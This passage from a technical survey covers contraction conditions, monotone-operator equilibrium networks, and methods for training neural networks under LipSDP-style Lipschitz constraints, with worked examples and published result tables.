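for some diagonal Q with positive entries and some ρ below 1. Control theorists call such a W Schur diagonally stable. The condition has a long history, which Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, trace back to Herbert Jaeger's echo-state condition of 2001, the case Q = I. Buehner and Young allowed other diagonal weights in 2006, and Miller and Hardt rediscovered the unweighted version in 2018.

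For the linear map Wx alone, Q need not be diagonal, and the map is a contraction in some weighted norm whenever all the eigenvalues of W are below 1 in absolute value. With an activation function, this eigenvalue condition is not enough. For example, the matrix with rows (1.5, −1) and (1, −0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, so applying it repeatedly drives every vector to zero. But with ReLU and the biases 0 and −10, the update has two equilibria, (0, 0) and (40, 20), so it isn't a contraction in any norm. Near (0, 0) the second neuron is off and no longer inhibits the first, so any small positive value of the first neuron grows because its weight on itself is 1.5.

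### Using the fact that slopes are not negative

The condition W'QW ⪯ ρ²Q covers every activation function with slopes between −1 and 1. ReLU and tanh never slope downwards, and Gokhale and colleagues use this fact to admit more weights. For the repeated update, they look for a diagonal Q and a second positive definite matrix P, which need not be diagonal, such that

```
| −ρ²P    W'Q     |
|  QW     P − 2Q  |   ⪯ 0
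```

The proof uses the same step as LipSDP. Let d be the difference between two states before the update and h the difference after it. The inputs to the neurons differ by z = Wd. Evaluating the matrix's quadratic form at the vector (d, h) gives

h'Ph − ρ²d'Pd + 2h'Q(Wd − h) ≤ 0.

The last term on the left is the sum of the slope restrictions 2qᵢhᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ), so it is never negative. Hence h'Ph ≤ ρ²d'Pd, and the update contracts by a factor of ρ in the norm given by P. Q contains only the multipliers, one for each neuron, so P no longer has to be diagonal.

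A small example shows the gain from restricting slopes to between 0 and 1. Let both rows of W be (0.8, −0.8), so both neurons receive 0.8(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ − x₂ changes by d, both outputs change by amounts between 0 and 0.8d, so the difference between them changes by at most 0.8|d|. If slopes of −1 were also possible, the outputs could change in opposite directions, and each step could multiply the change in x₁ − x₂ by −1.6 or 1.6. The matrix inequality includes the slope restriction, and it holds for ρ = 0.88 with Q = 1.1I and with P having rows (1.2, −1) and (−1, 1.2).

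The same layer also defines a system in continuous time,

dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + Bu + b),

in which the state moves gradually towards the layer's output instead of jumping to it. This system contracts at the rate c > 0 if the distance between any two runs shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. The squared distance d'Pd changes at the rate 2d'P(h − d), and adding the slope restrictions again gives a matrix inequality. After simplification by the Schur complement, and wherever the inverses exist, the four conditions are as follows.

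| Slopes of σ | Repeated update, factor ρ | Continuous time, rate c |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | W'QW ⪯ ρ²Q | W'QW + PQ⁻¹P ⪯ 2(1 − c)P |
| 0 to 1 | W'Q(2Q − P)⁻¹QW ⪯ ρ²P, with 2Q ≻ P | (P + W'Q)Q⁻¹(P + QW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)P |

For a single neuron with weight w on itself, three of these reduce to |w| < 1. The condition for slopes from 0 to 1 in continuous time reduces to w < 1, so it allows inhibition of any strength. In larger networks, this condition still requires every neuron's weight on itself to be below 1, which rules out the example with two equilibria.

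Gokhale and colleagues proved that any W that satisfies the condition for slopes from −1 to 1 also satisfies it for slopes from 0 to 1, and that any W that satisfies the condition for the repeated update also satisfies it in continuous time, with the rate (1 − ρ²)/2. The actual rate is at least 1 − ρ, since d'Ph is at most ρd'Pd when the update contracts by ρ. Continuous time with slopes from 0 to 1 therefore allows the most weights, and the repeated update with slopes from −1 to 1 allows the fewest. The conditions also cover Hopfield networks, which apply the activation function before the weights and compute Wσ(x) + Bu. W satisfies the condition for one form exactly when its transpose W' satisfies it for the other.

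For a fixed ρ or c, a change of variables turns each condition into a linear matrix inequality. For example, the unknowns become P, Q and the product QW in the condition for the repeated update with slopes from 0 to 1. A solver can then search for the weights and the norm together.

### What "sharp" means

Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp, meaning that adding up slope restrictions with multipliers can't give a tighter condition (*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*). A network that fails these conditions may still contract. An exact test for a given norm has to consider every combination of slopes. In continuous time, it is enough to check the 2ⁿ combinations in which each of the n neurons has slope 0 or 1, as Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023) show in *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights*. For 100 neurons, that is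 about 10³⁰ matrix inequalities, while the sharp conditions need only one, with 200 rows.

For symmetric W whose largest eigenvalue α is between 0 and 1, however, the condition for slopes from 0 to 1 gives the continuous-time system a contraction rate of 1 − α. This is the best rate that holds for the whole class of activation functions, because the class includes the identity function, for which the rate is exactly 1 − α. Centorrino and colleagues had already found this rate and the norm that achieves it. For example, a symmetric W with eigenvalues 0.5 and −12 has spectral norm 12, yet the continuous-time system contracts at the rate 0.5 in a norm that weights lengths along the second eigenvector six times as heavily as lengths along the first.

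### A unique equilibrium without a contracting iteration

An implicit network needs its equation to have exactly one solution for every input. A contracting update guarantees this through Banach's theorem, and so does a contracting continuous-time system, but neither is necessary. The continuous-time system can contract even when the update doesn't.

The single neuron x ← ReLU(1 − 4x), with weight w = −4, has only one equilibrium, x = 0.2. Starting from 0, the iteration alternates between 0 and 1. Every start except 0.2 itself ends in this cycle, because each step multiplies the error by −4 until the neuron switches off. In continuous time, the same neuron follows ẋ = −x + ReLU(1 − 4x) and contracts at rate 1, because the right-hand side has slope −1 or −5.

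Taking small steps along the continuous-time system restores convergence. With step 0.2, the update becomes

x ← 0.8x + 0.2 ReLU(1 − 4x).

The update has slope 0.8 where the neuron is off and 0 where it is on, so it is a contraction with factor 0.8. Starting from 1, it goes through 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and reaches 0.2 exactly on the eighth iteration. The step size must be below 0.4, or the update would again fail to settle near 0.2.

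Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, gave a condition for a unique equilibrium that requires neither kind of contraction. It is

I − (W + W')/2 ⪰ mI for some m > 0,

or equivalently, d'(d − Wd) ≥ m‖d‖² for every vector d. Uniqueness follows in two lines. Suppose that x and y both solve the equation for the same input, and let h = x − y. The slope restrictions give h'(Wh − h) ≥ 0, while the condition gives h'(h − Wh) ≥ m‖h‖². Both can hold only if h = 0. The same calculation for two different inputs u and v shows that the states differ by at most ‖B‖/m times ‖u − v‖, so the network also has a Lipschitz bound.

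To prove that an equilibrium exists, Winston and Kolter used monotone operators. An operator F is monotone if (F(x) − F(y))'(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y, which for functions of one variable means that F never decreases. They rewrote the equilibrium equation so that its solutions are the zeros of a sum of two monotone operators, the linear map (I − W)x − Bu − b and an operator that represents the activation function. Under the condition on W, this sum has exactly one zero.

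The theory also supplies algorithms, known as splitting methods, which handle the two operators in turn. The simplest is forward-backward splitting. For ReLU it is the update

x ← ReLU((1 − α)x + α(Wx + Bu + b)),

which averages inside the activation function. It converges when α is below 2m/‖I − W‖². For the neuron with w = −4, this limit is 0.4, and α = 0.2 gives the right answer in one step from any start. Peaceman–Rachford splitting converges for every positive α and usually takes fewer steps, but it requires the inverse of I + α(I − W).

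### How the solver affects training

In Winston and Kolter's experiments, a unique solution was of little use without a reliable way to find it. Besides their own model, monDEQ, they trained standard deep equilibrium models with the same structure, using Broyden's method, a general-purpose equation solver, to find the equilibrium. The standard models all diverged within a few epochs (passes through the training data), even when the solver was allowed 300 steps. This happened both with unconstrained weights and with weights that satisfied the monotonicity condition, which guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution.

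Training was stable with splitting methods. Winston and Kolter compared monDEQ with a neural ODE and an augmented neural ODE, both of which compute their hidden state by solving a differential equation. Each model had about 170,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, monDEQ trained for 40 epochs in 1.4 hours, compared with 4.4 hours for the neural ODE and 3.3 for the augmented one. On average, monDEQ needed 20 solver steps per batch, while the neural ODE needed 96 evaluations and the augmented one needed 90.

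The number of steps rose during training, however, because ‖I − W‖ grew. On a large trained network, forward-backward splitting failed to converge for α above 0.125. Peaceman–Rachford could be much faster with a well-chosen α, and for convolutional layers the Fourier transform keeps the inverse practical, though it takes two to three times as long as ordinary convolutions. The inverse is a bigger problem on large graphs. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* says that computing it destroys the zeros in the connection matrix and prevents each node from working only with its neighbours. A contracting continuous-time system avoids the inverse but allows a smaller set of weights.

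*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) starts from the same pair of operators and the fact that splitting methods shrink the error by a fixed factor per step when the linear operator is strongly monotone.

### Weighting the monotonicity condition

The monotonicity condition uses the ordinary Euclidean norm, so it excludes some networks for which the plain iteration converges. For example, let W have rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). The second neuron does not depend on the state and the first depends only on the second, so the network is feed-forward and the iteration reaches its equilibrium in two steps. The condition still fails, because the symmetric matrix 2I − W − W' has the eigenvalue −1.

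Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, solved this with one positive weight per neuron. They require a diagonal Q such that

2Q − QW − W'Q ≻ 0.

In the example, Q = diag(1, 3) works. A suitable Q exists for every feed-forward network, however large its weights. The uniqueness proof is the same as before, except that each slope restriction is multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of Q.

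This condition is known as diagonal stability of W − I, and every W that passes Gokhale and colleagues' continuous-time test for slopes from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The converse is false. Their counterexample is the matrix

```
W  =  |  0   4 |
      | −4   0 |
```

Since W + W' = 0, even the unweighted monotonicity condition holds, with m = 1. But the continuous-time system with ReLU does not contract in any fixed quadratic norm. To contract in the norm given by a matrix P with diagonal entries p₁₁ and p₂₂, it would need p₂₂ > 4p₁₁ where only the first neuron is on and p₁₁ > 4p₂₂ where only the second is on, and no positive numbers satisfy both. Kozachkov and colleagues had earlier given the same construction with any number from 2 upwards in place of 4.

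This example also shows why checking eigenvalues point by point is unsafe. At every state, the linearized system has eigenvalues with real part −1, which suggests stability. Kozachkov and colleagues point out that several machine-learning papers wrongly treated such eigenvalues as proof that a nonlinear system is stable. This system does converge to its equilibrium when the input is constant, by a 1992 result of Matsuoka that they cite. It may also contract in a time-varying norm. Kozachkov and colleagues proved this for diagonally stable weights when the activation slopes change slowly enough, and left the general case open.

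A solver for the equilibrium doesn't have to follow the continuous-time system. For the same W, forward-backward splitting with α = 1/17 multiplies Euclidean distances between states by at most √(16/17), about 0.97. It averages inside the activation function, so W acts on the whole state before any neuron switches off, and the rotation by W hardly changes lengths when the step is small. Averaging outside the activation function lets ReLU remove one of the two connections, and the other can then stretch the state unopposed.

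The counterexample also refutes Revay and colleagues' proposition that diagonal stability makes the continuous-time system contract in a fixed weighted norm. Their system applies W after σ, but the example works in that form too. Their proof needs a matrix containing the complex number 1/(1 + iω) to be positive definite at every frequency ω, but it keeps only the real part of that number. With W as above, Q = I and ω = 1, the full matrix has the eigenvalue −2. They also described the equilibrium as the minimum of a convex function, which is right only if QW is symmetric. Neither error affects the existence of a unique equilibrium, which follows from the monotone-operator argument with lengths weighted by Q.

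### Adding a Lipschitz bound

The main purpose of Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks, or LBEN, is to fix the network's sensitivity in advance. For a chosen bound L on the map from the input u to the output Cx, Revay and colleagues strengthened their condition to

2Q − QW − W'Q − (C'C + QBB'Q)/L ≻ 0.

This is the LipSDP argument applied to an implicit layer. When the input changes by δ, the state by h and the output by Ch, the inequality and its Schur complement give

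L‖δ‖² − ‖Ch‖²/L ≥ 2h'Q(Wh + Bδ − h) ≥ 0,

where the last step is again the sum of slope restrictions. So ‖Ch‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The same kind of constraint later went into recurrent equilibrium networks, which place an implicit layer inside a system with memory.

Revay and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 80 hidden neurons. They compared the imposed bounds with the largest sensitivity an adversarial search could find. They also measured the error after a gradient-based attack moved each image by up to 5 in Euclidean distance.

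| Network | Imposed bound L | Largest sensitivity found | Test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% |
| monDEQ | none | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% |
| LBEN | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% |
| LBEN | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% |
| LBEN | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% |

The bounds of 1 and 0.2 are close to tight, since the search found sensitivities of at least 86% of what they permit. Accuracy drops little until the bound becomes very small. The unconstrained network was about 30 times as sensitive as monDEQ and no more accurate, although it did slightly better under this attack. The attack results are measurements rather than guarantees, because a stronger attack could find more errors.

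On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a convolutional network with a bound of 2 had an error rate of 22.75%, against 19.5% for monDEQ. The search found a sensitivity of only 0.8, so the bound was looser here. Revay and colleagues suspected that the cause was the more restrictive multipliers they used for the convolutional network.

### A formula for all the admissible weights

Gokhale and colleagues also found a formula that produces exactly the weights satisfying their continuous-time condition for slopes from 0 to 1. The condition says that Q^(−1/2)(P + QW), multiplied by its own transpose from the left, is at most 4(1 − c)P. This holds exactly when

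Q^(−1/2)(P + QW) = 2√(1 − c) S P^(1/2)

for some matrix S with spectral norm at most 1. Solving for W gives

W = 2√(1 − c) Q^(−1/2) S P^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P.

The last step is to generate Q, P and S from unconstrained parameters. The diagonal entries of Q are exponentials of free numbers, so they are always positive. A free matrix Y gives P^(1/2) = Y'Y + εI, where a small positive ε keeps it positive definite. Another free matrix X gives S = X(I + X'X)^(−1/2), whose spectral norm is always below 1. Gradient descent can update all the free parameters without constraints, and every W it produces passes the test.

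For one neuron, the formula becomes w = 2√(1 − c)st − t², with s between −1 and 1 and t positive. The largest possible w is 1 − c, and there is no lower bound, which matches the earlier condition. The cycling neuron with w = −4 corresponds to s = 0 and t = 2.

The corresponding formula for monDEQ is W = (1 − m)I − A'A + G − G', with free matrices A and G. LBEN multiplies a matrix of this kind by a free positive diagonal matrix. Both can produce the rotating matrix with entries 4 and −4, but the 2026 formula can't. LBEN can also produce every W that the 2026 formula produces for a positive c, as long as no Lipschitz bound is imposed.

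### Weights that depend on the input

For their experiments, Gokhale and colleagues let the weights change with the input. Small feed-forward networks read the image u and output the free numbers in the formula, along with a bias vector, so the layer solves

x = σ(W(u)x + b(u)).

For any one image, W(u) is fixed during the iteration and passes the contraction test, so the continuous-time system still converges to a unique equilibrium.

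Their comparison includes these results, where data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images as well.

| Data | Method | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LBEN | not given | 98.2% |
| MNIST | monDEQ | 84,000 | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Gokhale and colleagues | 89,000 | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBEN | not given | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | monDEQ | 172,000 | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 78.27% |
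| CIFAR-10, augmented | monDEQ | 854,000 | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 82.30% |

With augmentation, their network matches that monDEQ with less than a sixth of the parameters, but it doesn't match the best monDEQ. Winston and Kolter also trained one that processes images at several resolutions, with about a million parameters, and it reached 89.0% with augmentation. The 2026 comparison omits this result. The MNIST figures also mix architectures, since the 99.1% is for a convolutional monDEQ. The fully connected version reached 98.1%, about the same as LBEN.

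Gokhale and colleagues attribute their results to greater expressivity, meaning that their network can represent a wider range of functions. Their set of admissible matrices is smaller than LBEN's, so the size of the set can't explain their results relative to LBEN. The input-dependent weights are a more likely cause, but the comparison doesn't include a version of their network with fixed weights, so it can't separate the effect of these weights from other differences in design and training.

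Input-dependent weights can also remove the single Lipschitz bound that covers every pair of inputs when the weights are fixed. The equilibrium's sensitivity to u can grow without limit, even if W(u) and b(u) themselves have Lipschitz bounds. For example, a single ReLU neuron with b(u) = u and w(u) = ½ sin u, so that w never exceeds ½, has the equilibrium x = u/(1 − ½ sin u) for positive u. At each positive multiple of 2π, the slope of x is 1 + u/2, which exceeds any fixed bound for large enough u.

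*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* proves that a local bound remains. Suppose that W(u) and b(u) have the Lipschitz bounds L_W and L_b, and that one Q satisfies 2Q − QW(u) − W(u)'Q ⪰ 2δI for every u, with δ > 0. Then

‖x(u) − x(v)‖ ≤ (‖Q‖/δ)(L_W‖x(v)‖ + L_b)‖u − v‖.

The term ‖x(v)‖ appears because a change in W has a larger effect when it multiplies a larger state. The bound is finite near any given image, and because pixel values have a limited range, a finite bound also holds over all images. But the contraction test alone doesn't determine the size of that bound. Gokhale and colleagues report the accuracy of their image classifiers but not their sensitivity, so their experiments establish that the networks have well-defined outputs but don't show how much altering an image could change those outputs.

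## Keeping the constraint satisfied during training

A gradient step is computed from the loss alone, so weights that satisfy a matrix inequality before the step may violate it afterwards. Gokhale and colleagues avoid this in their contracting networks by using a formula that only produces weights satisfying the inequality. Such a formula is harder to find for feed-forward networks with a LipSDP bound, because the inequality contains products of the weights and the multipliers, and both are unknown.

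### Weights times multipliers

For one hidden layer, applying the Schur complement to the term W₂'W₂ turns the LipSDP inequality into

```
|  L²I    −W₁'T    0   |
| −TW₁     2T     −W₂' |
|  0      −W₂      I   |   ⪰ 0
```

The constraint is linear in L² and the multipliers in T when the weights are fixed, and linear in L² and the weights when T is fixed. When the weights and T are both unknown, the product TW₁ makes it nonlinear.

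The admissible weights don't form a convex set. For example, the ReLU network w₂σ(w₁x) has Lipschitz constant |w₁w₂|. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both satisfy a bound of 1, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), violates it with a constant of about 1.56.

A change of variables removes the difficulty. If V = TW₁ is treated as an unknown, the matrix is jointly linear in V, T, W₂ and L², and the weights can be recovered afterwards as W₁ = T⁻¹V. Wang and Manchester (2023) do this at any depth in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* by multiplying each hidden layer's weights by that layer's multipliers. For the single neuron with L = 1, the inequality becomes v² + w₂² ≤ 2t, which describes a convex set. In the coordinates (v, t, w₂), the two networks above are (0.5, 0.25, 0.5) and (2, 4, 2). Their midpoint is (1.25, 2.125, 1.25), which gives weights of about 0.59 and 1.25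 and a Lipschitz constant of only 0.74.

The change of coordinates makes the set of allowed networks convex, but training is still non-convex because the loss is not a convex function of the network's weights in either set of coordinates.

If the activation function's slopes have a positive lower limit α, the inequality gains a term in W₁'TW₁ whose sign makes the feasible set non-convex, and neither the substitution nor the Schur complement removes it. Pauli and colleagues therefore used α = 0 in their 2020 training method. This allows a wider range of slopes, which loosens some bounds. For σ(2x) − σ(x) with slopes between 0.2 and 1, the best provable Lipschitz bound rises from 1.8 to 2. Convolutional layers also restrict the multipliers. Their matrices repeat the same few weights in every row, and multiplying the rows by different numbers destroys this repetition, so all the neurons of a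 channel have to share one multiplier.

Fixing T in advance avoids the product but excludes some networks that satisfy the Lipschitz bound. For the single neuron with t = 1 and L = 1, the condition is w₁² + w₂² ≤ 2. This rules out the weights (2, 0.5), although the network they define has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Projecting after each step

The most direct method takes an ordinary gradient step and then replaces the weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the constraint. When the constraint is only a cap c on each layer's spectral norm, as in the contracting Newton solver of Chevalier and colleagues, the nearest matrix has an explicit formula. The layer's weight matrix can be written as W = UΣV', where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values of W along its diagonal. The nearest matrix is the same product with every singular value above c replaced by c.

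This is the nearest matrix when distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. Multiplying by orthogonal matrices changes neither this distance nor the spectral norm, so the task is to find the matrix Y nearest to Σ among those with spectral norm at most c. No entry of such a Y can exceed c, so wherever a singular value sᵢ is above c, the corresponding diagonal entry of Y is at least sᵢ − c below it. The squared distance from Y to Σ is therefore at least the sum of (sᵢ − c)² over those singular values, and clipping achieves exactly this bound.

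Clipping the singular values at c requires one singular value decomposition per layer and no semidefinite solver. The decomposition takes time that grows with the cube of the layer's width. Clipping also changes the weights less than dividing the whole matrix by its norm. With c = 1, clipping turns the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 into one with entries 1 and 0.5, while division gives 1 and 0.17, weakening a direction that was already within the limit. For a convolution, a Fourier transform splits the computation into small blocks, one per frequency, but clipping generally produces a kernel as large as the image instead of the usual 3 × 3 pixels.

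The cap holds after every projection, but it controls only the product bound. No comparable formula exists for projecting onto the LipSDP constraint, so each step requires solving a semidefinite program. Wang and Manchester put the practical limit for such methods at around 1,000 neurons.

Parseval networks penalize the distance between W'W and the identity, a correction that takes less computation but is less exact. Brau and colleagues point out that with a suitable step size, gradient descent on this penalty is a known algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix. Each step replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999 over four steps. Only a few such steps are practical after each training update, so the weights end up close to orthogonal and the bound holds only approximately.

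An optimiser can also update a weight matrix W so that it stays orthogonal. It computes W'G, where G is the gradient of the loss, takes the antisymmetric part S = (W'G − G'W)/2, and updates W to W exp(−αS), where α is the step size. The exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new W is orthogonal too, and its spectral norm is exactly 1 at every step. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels. They describe a recent network, LipNeXt, that works around this by combining orthogonal matrices with fixed shifts of the image.

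### Splitting the problem in two

In 2020, Pauli and colleagues brought the LipSDP inequality itself into training with the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. (The multipliers in the name have nothing to do with those in T.) The method keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, W, goes into the loss. The other, W̄, has to satisfy the matrix inequality. Each round has three steps:

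1. Train W by gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty for differing from W̄.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for the W̄ that satisfies the inequality and lies closest to W, after adjusting for the correction from earlier rounds.
3. Add the remaining difference between W and W̄ to this correction, so that a lasting disagreement costs more in later rounds.

One variant adds a multiple of L² to the objective, so the bound is also optimized in step 2. The other fixes L at a desired value. Both keep the multipliers in T fixed, for example at the values LipSDP computes for a previously trained network. Pauli and colleagues note that a further step could update T as well, but that this would require more computation.

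If L is fixed, W̄ satisfies the bound in every round. W may not satisfy it until the two copies agree, and there is no proof that they ever will, because the loss isn't convex. Someone who stops early should therefore use W̄ as the network and check its accuracy, since the gradient steps tuned W rather than W̄.

Both experiments used the variant that penalises L². The MNIST network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons, and its input images were shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels.

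| Training on MNIST | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6 | 96.65% | 56 s |
| Penalty on squared weights | 9.49 | 90.58% | 57 s |
| ADMM with LipSDP | 8.74 | 96.45% | 2,566 s |

Penalising the squared weights lowers the bound as far as ADMM does, but reduces accuracy by six percentage points. ADMM loses almost no accuracy because it restricts only the combinations of weights that raise the bound, but it takes 45 times as long as ordinary training. Each semidefinite program took 111 seconds to solve, about twice as long as an entire ordinary training run, even though the network had only 50 hidden neurons. On a small problem with two-dimensional data and three classes, ADMM reached a bound of 67.2 and an accuracy of 90.56%, compared with 242 and 88.66% for ordinary training.

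ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, extended this approach so that T need not stay fixed and α need not be 0. Their method, Lip-Loop, first splits the activation function into a straight line and a remainder with slopes between −1 and 1. For ReLU, σ(v) = v/2 + |v|/2. After this split and a change of variables, the Lipschitz condition is convex in the transformed weights, the multipliers and L² together.

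With one hidden layer, the linear part contributes ½W₂W₁x to the output, but the convex condition treats ½W₂W₁ as a separate unknown and doesn't force it to match W₁ and W₂. ADMM has to make them agree over successive rounds, and ul Abdeen and colleagues acknowledge that this link is non-convex and that convergence isn't guaranteed. Before convergence, the copy that satisfies the inequality may not correspond to any feed-forward network, so the bound is available only at the end. Each round also requires solving a semidefinite program, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons. On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2 and 96.3% for the 2020 method.

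### Logarithmic barriers

Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, removed the semidefinite program from the training loop. They minimise

loss − μ log det M

by gradient descent, where M is the LipSDP matrix and μ is a small positive number. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. As the weights approach the edge of the permitted set, the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero and the added term grows without limit, so it pushes the weights back. In the simplest case, M has rows (1, w) and (w, 1) and the term is −μ log(1 − w²). Its slope is about 9.5μ at w = 0.9 and 99.5μ at w = 0.99.

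A large step could still jump across the barrier. The determinant alone wouldn't reveal this, since two negative eigenvalues have a positive product. The method therefore computes a Cholesky factorisation, which writes M as a lower triangular matrix times its transpose and succeeds exactly when M is positive definite. The check adds no extra computation because the gradient already needs the inverse of M, which comes from the same factorisation. Pauli and colleagues choose small steps and shrink them as training goes on. Training has to start inside the permitted set, which is easy with small initial weights. The bound then holds at every step that passes the check.

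The method is fast mostly because the zeros in M allow it to factorise the matrix layer by layer. Ten layers of 100 neurons require ten factorisations of size 100 instead of one of size 1,000, which is roughly a hundredth of the work. Gradient descent also doesn't require the constraint to be convex, so the method can train the multipliers along with the weights.

For two-dimensional data, a cap of 50 and two hidden layers of 10 neurons, Pauli and colleagues compared the methods over 20 random initialisations.

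| Method | Mean bound | Accuracy | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10,780 | 86.8% | 1 |
| Projection by semidefinite program | 48.3 | 90.2% | 7.35 |
| ADMM | 46.1 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| Barrier, fixed multipliers | 48.0 | 90.4% | 1.30 |
| Barrier, trained multipliers | 43.9 | 90.3% | 1.15 |

The barrier method is about as accurate as projection and much faster, and the difference in speed grows with the size of the network. On MNIST, with hidden layers of 100 and 30 neurons and a cap of 20 on the Lipschitz bound, the barrier method took 1.74 times as long as ordinary training. It reached 98.2% accuracy with a mean bound of 16.7, while unconstrained training reached 97.8% with a mean bound of 597. Pauli and colleagues also reran the ADMM code on MNIST and got 88.3% accuracy, which they treat as evidence for the barrier method. But the ADMM networks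 had a mean bound of 7.8, so part of the accuracy gap may come from the tighter bound. The evidence on running time is stronger, since ADMM took 104 times as long as ordinary training in the same framework.

Their largest experiment trained a Wasserstein generative adversarial network on 18 × 18 pixel digits. In such a network, a generator produces artificial images, and a discriminator scores images so that real ones get higher scores than artificial ones. The difference in average score estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images, but only if the discriminator has a Lipschitz bound of 1. To limit the Lipschitz constant, the original method restricts every weight to a small interval, and a later one penalises steep gradients at sampled points.

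| Constraint on the discriminator | Mean upper bound afterwards | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight in a small interval | 0.0053 | 1 |
| Penalty on gradients | 1,234 | 1.15 |
| Barrier, trained multipliers | 1.38 | 2.42 |

The figure of 1.38 is consistent with the bound of 1 that the barrier enforced during training, because the two were computed differently. The barrier used separate multipliers. LipSDP took too much computation to run on these discriminators, so Pauli and colleagues computed the values in the table with a looser method that uses one shared multiplier and splits the network in two. The 1,234 is also a loose upper bound, so it shows that the gradient penalty left no useful guarantee but doesn't prove that the penalty failed. The 0.0053 is conclusive, because even a loose upper bound that small means the discriminator used less than 1% of the sensitivity it was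 allowed. After 100 epochs, only the barrier-trained system produced images that looked like digits, but all three methods ran with default or recommended settings, and better settings might have helped the other two.

### The Sandwich layer

The barrier method factors the LipSDP matrix to check that it is positive definite. Wang and Manchester start from the factors instead, so there is nothing to check. Consider a single hidden layer W₂σ(W₁x + b) with L = 1. Taking the Schur complement of the LipSDP matrix with respect to its upper left block gives the condition

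TW₁W₁'T + W₂'W₂ ⪯ 2T.

Write T = Ψ² for a positive diagonal matrix Ψ, and define A = Ψ⁻¹W₂'/√2 and B = ΨW₁/√2. Multiplying the condition by Ψ⁻¹ from both sides and dividing by 2 leaves

AA' + BB' ⪯ I.

It is enough to generate matrices for which AA' + BB' equals I. The Cayley transform does this. Take a free square matrix X and a free matrix Y, and set

Z = X − X' + Y'Y, A' = (I − Z)(I + Z)⁻¹, B' = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

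The inverse always exists because Z + Z' = 2Y'Y is positive semidefinite. To check the result, multiply AA' + BB' by I + Z' from the left and by I + Z from the right. This gives

(I − Z')(I − Z) + 4Y'Y = I − 2Y'Y + Z'Z + 4Y'Y = (I + Z')(I + Z),

so AA' + BB' = I. Solving the definitions of A and B for the weights gives the Sandwich layer,

√2 A'Ψ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

in which two weight matrices enclose the activation function. As in the formula of Gokhale and colleagues, exponentials of free numbers keep the diagonal positive, so every value of the free parameters gives a layer with Lipschitz bound 1. (The main text of the paper has T = Ψ²/2, but the proof in its appendix uses Ψ², which is correct.)

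With one neuron, one input and one output, X cancels and Z = y². Setting y = 1/2 gives A = 0.6 and B = −0.8, so the product of the neuron's two weights is 2AB = −0.96. Because A² + B² = 1, the absolute value of this product is at most 1 for every y. Ψ rescales the two weights without changing their product, so either weight can be large as long as the other is small. A cap on each weight's spectral norm would not allow this.

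When Sandwich layers follow one another, the outer matrix of one merges with the inner matrix of the next to form an ordinary feed-forward network. Scaling both the input and the output by √L gives any desired Lipschitz bound L. Wang and Manchester proved that this construction produces exactly the networks that satisfy the LipSDP inequality for L, so the bound holds at every step of training.

Fitting a square wave tests how much of the permitted sensitivity a trained network uses, because steeper slopes fit the jumps better. With a cap of 1, Sandwich networks reached slopes of 99.9% of the cap, and networks with orthogonal weight matrices reached 74.1%. With a cap of 10, the figures were 94.0% and 64.5%. The product of the spectral norms in the Sandwich network with a cap of 1 was about 66, so a method that capped this product at 1 could not have found these weights.

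Each training step requires one matrix inverse per layer. For convolutions, Wang and Manchester use the Fourier transform to split the inverse into many small ones that can be computed in parallel. A layer for 32 × 32 pixel images needs 544 of them, each as wide as the number of channels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an epoch took 19 seconds with 3 million parameters and 78 seconds with 48 million. Orthogonal layers took 20 and 55 seconds. After training, a program can store the finished matrices, but a convolutional Sandwich layer still needs Fourier transforms whenever it runs. *LipKernel* (2024) also uses the Cayley transform but produces ordinary convolution kernels, so the trained network runs as standard convolutions.

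### The SDP-based Lipschitz layer

Many image networks use skip connections, which the Sandwich layer lacks. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a layer with a skip connection that needs no matrix inverse,

x − 2WD⁻¹σ(W'x + b),

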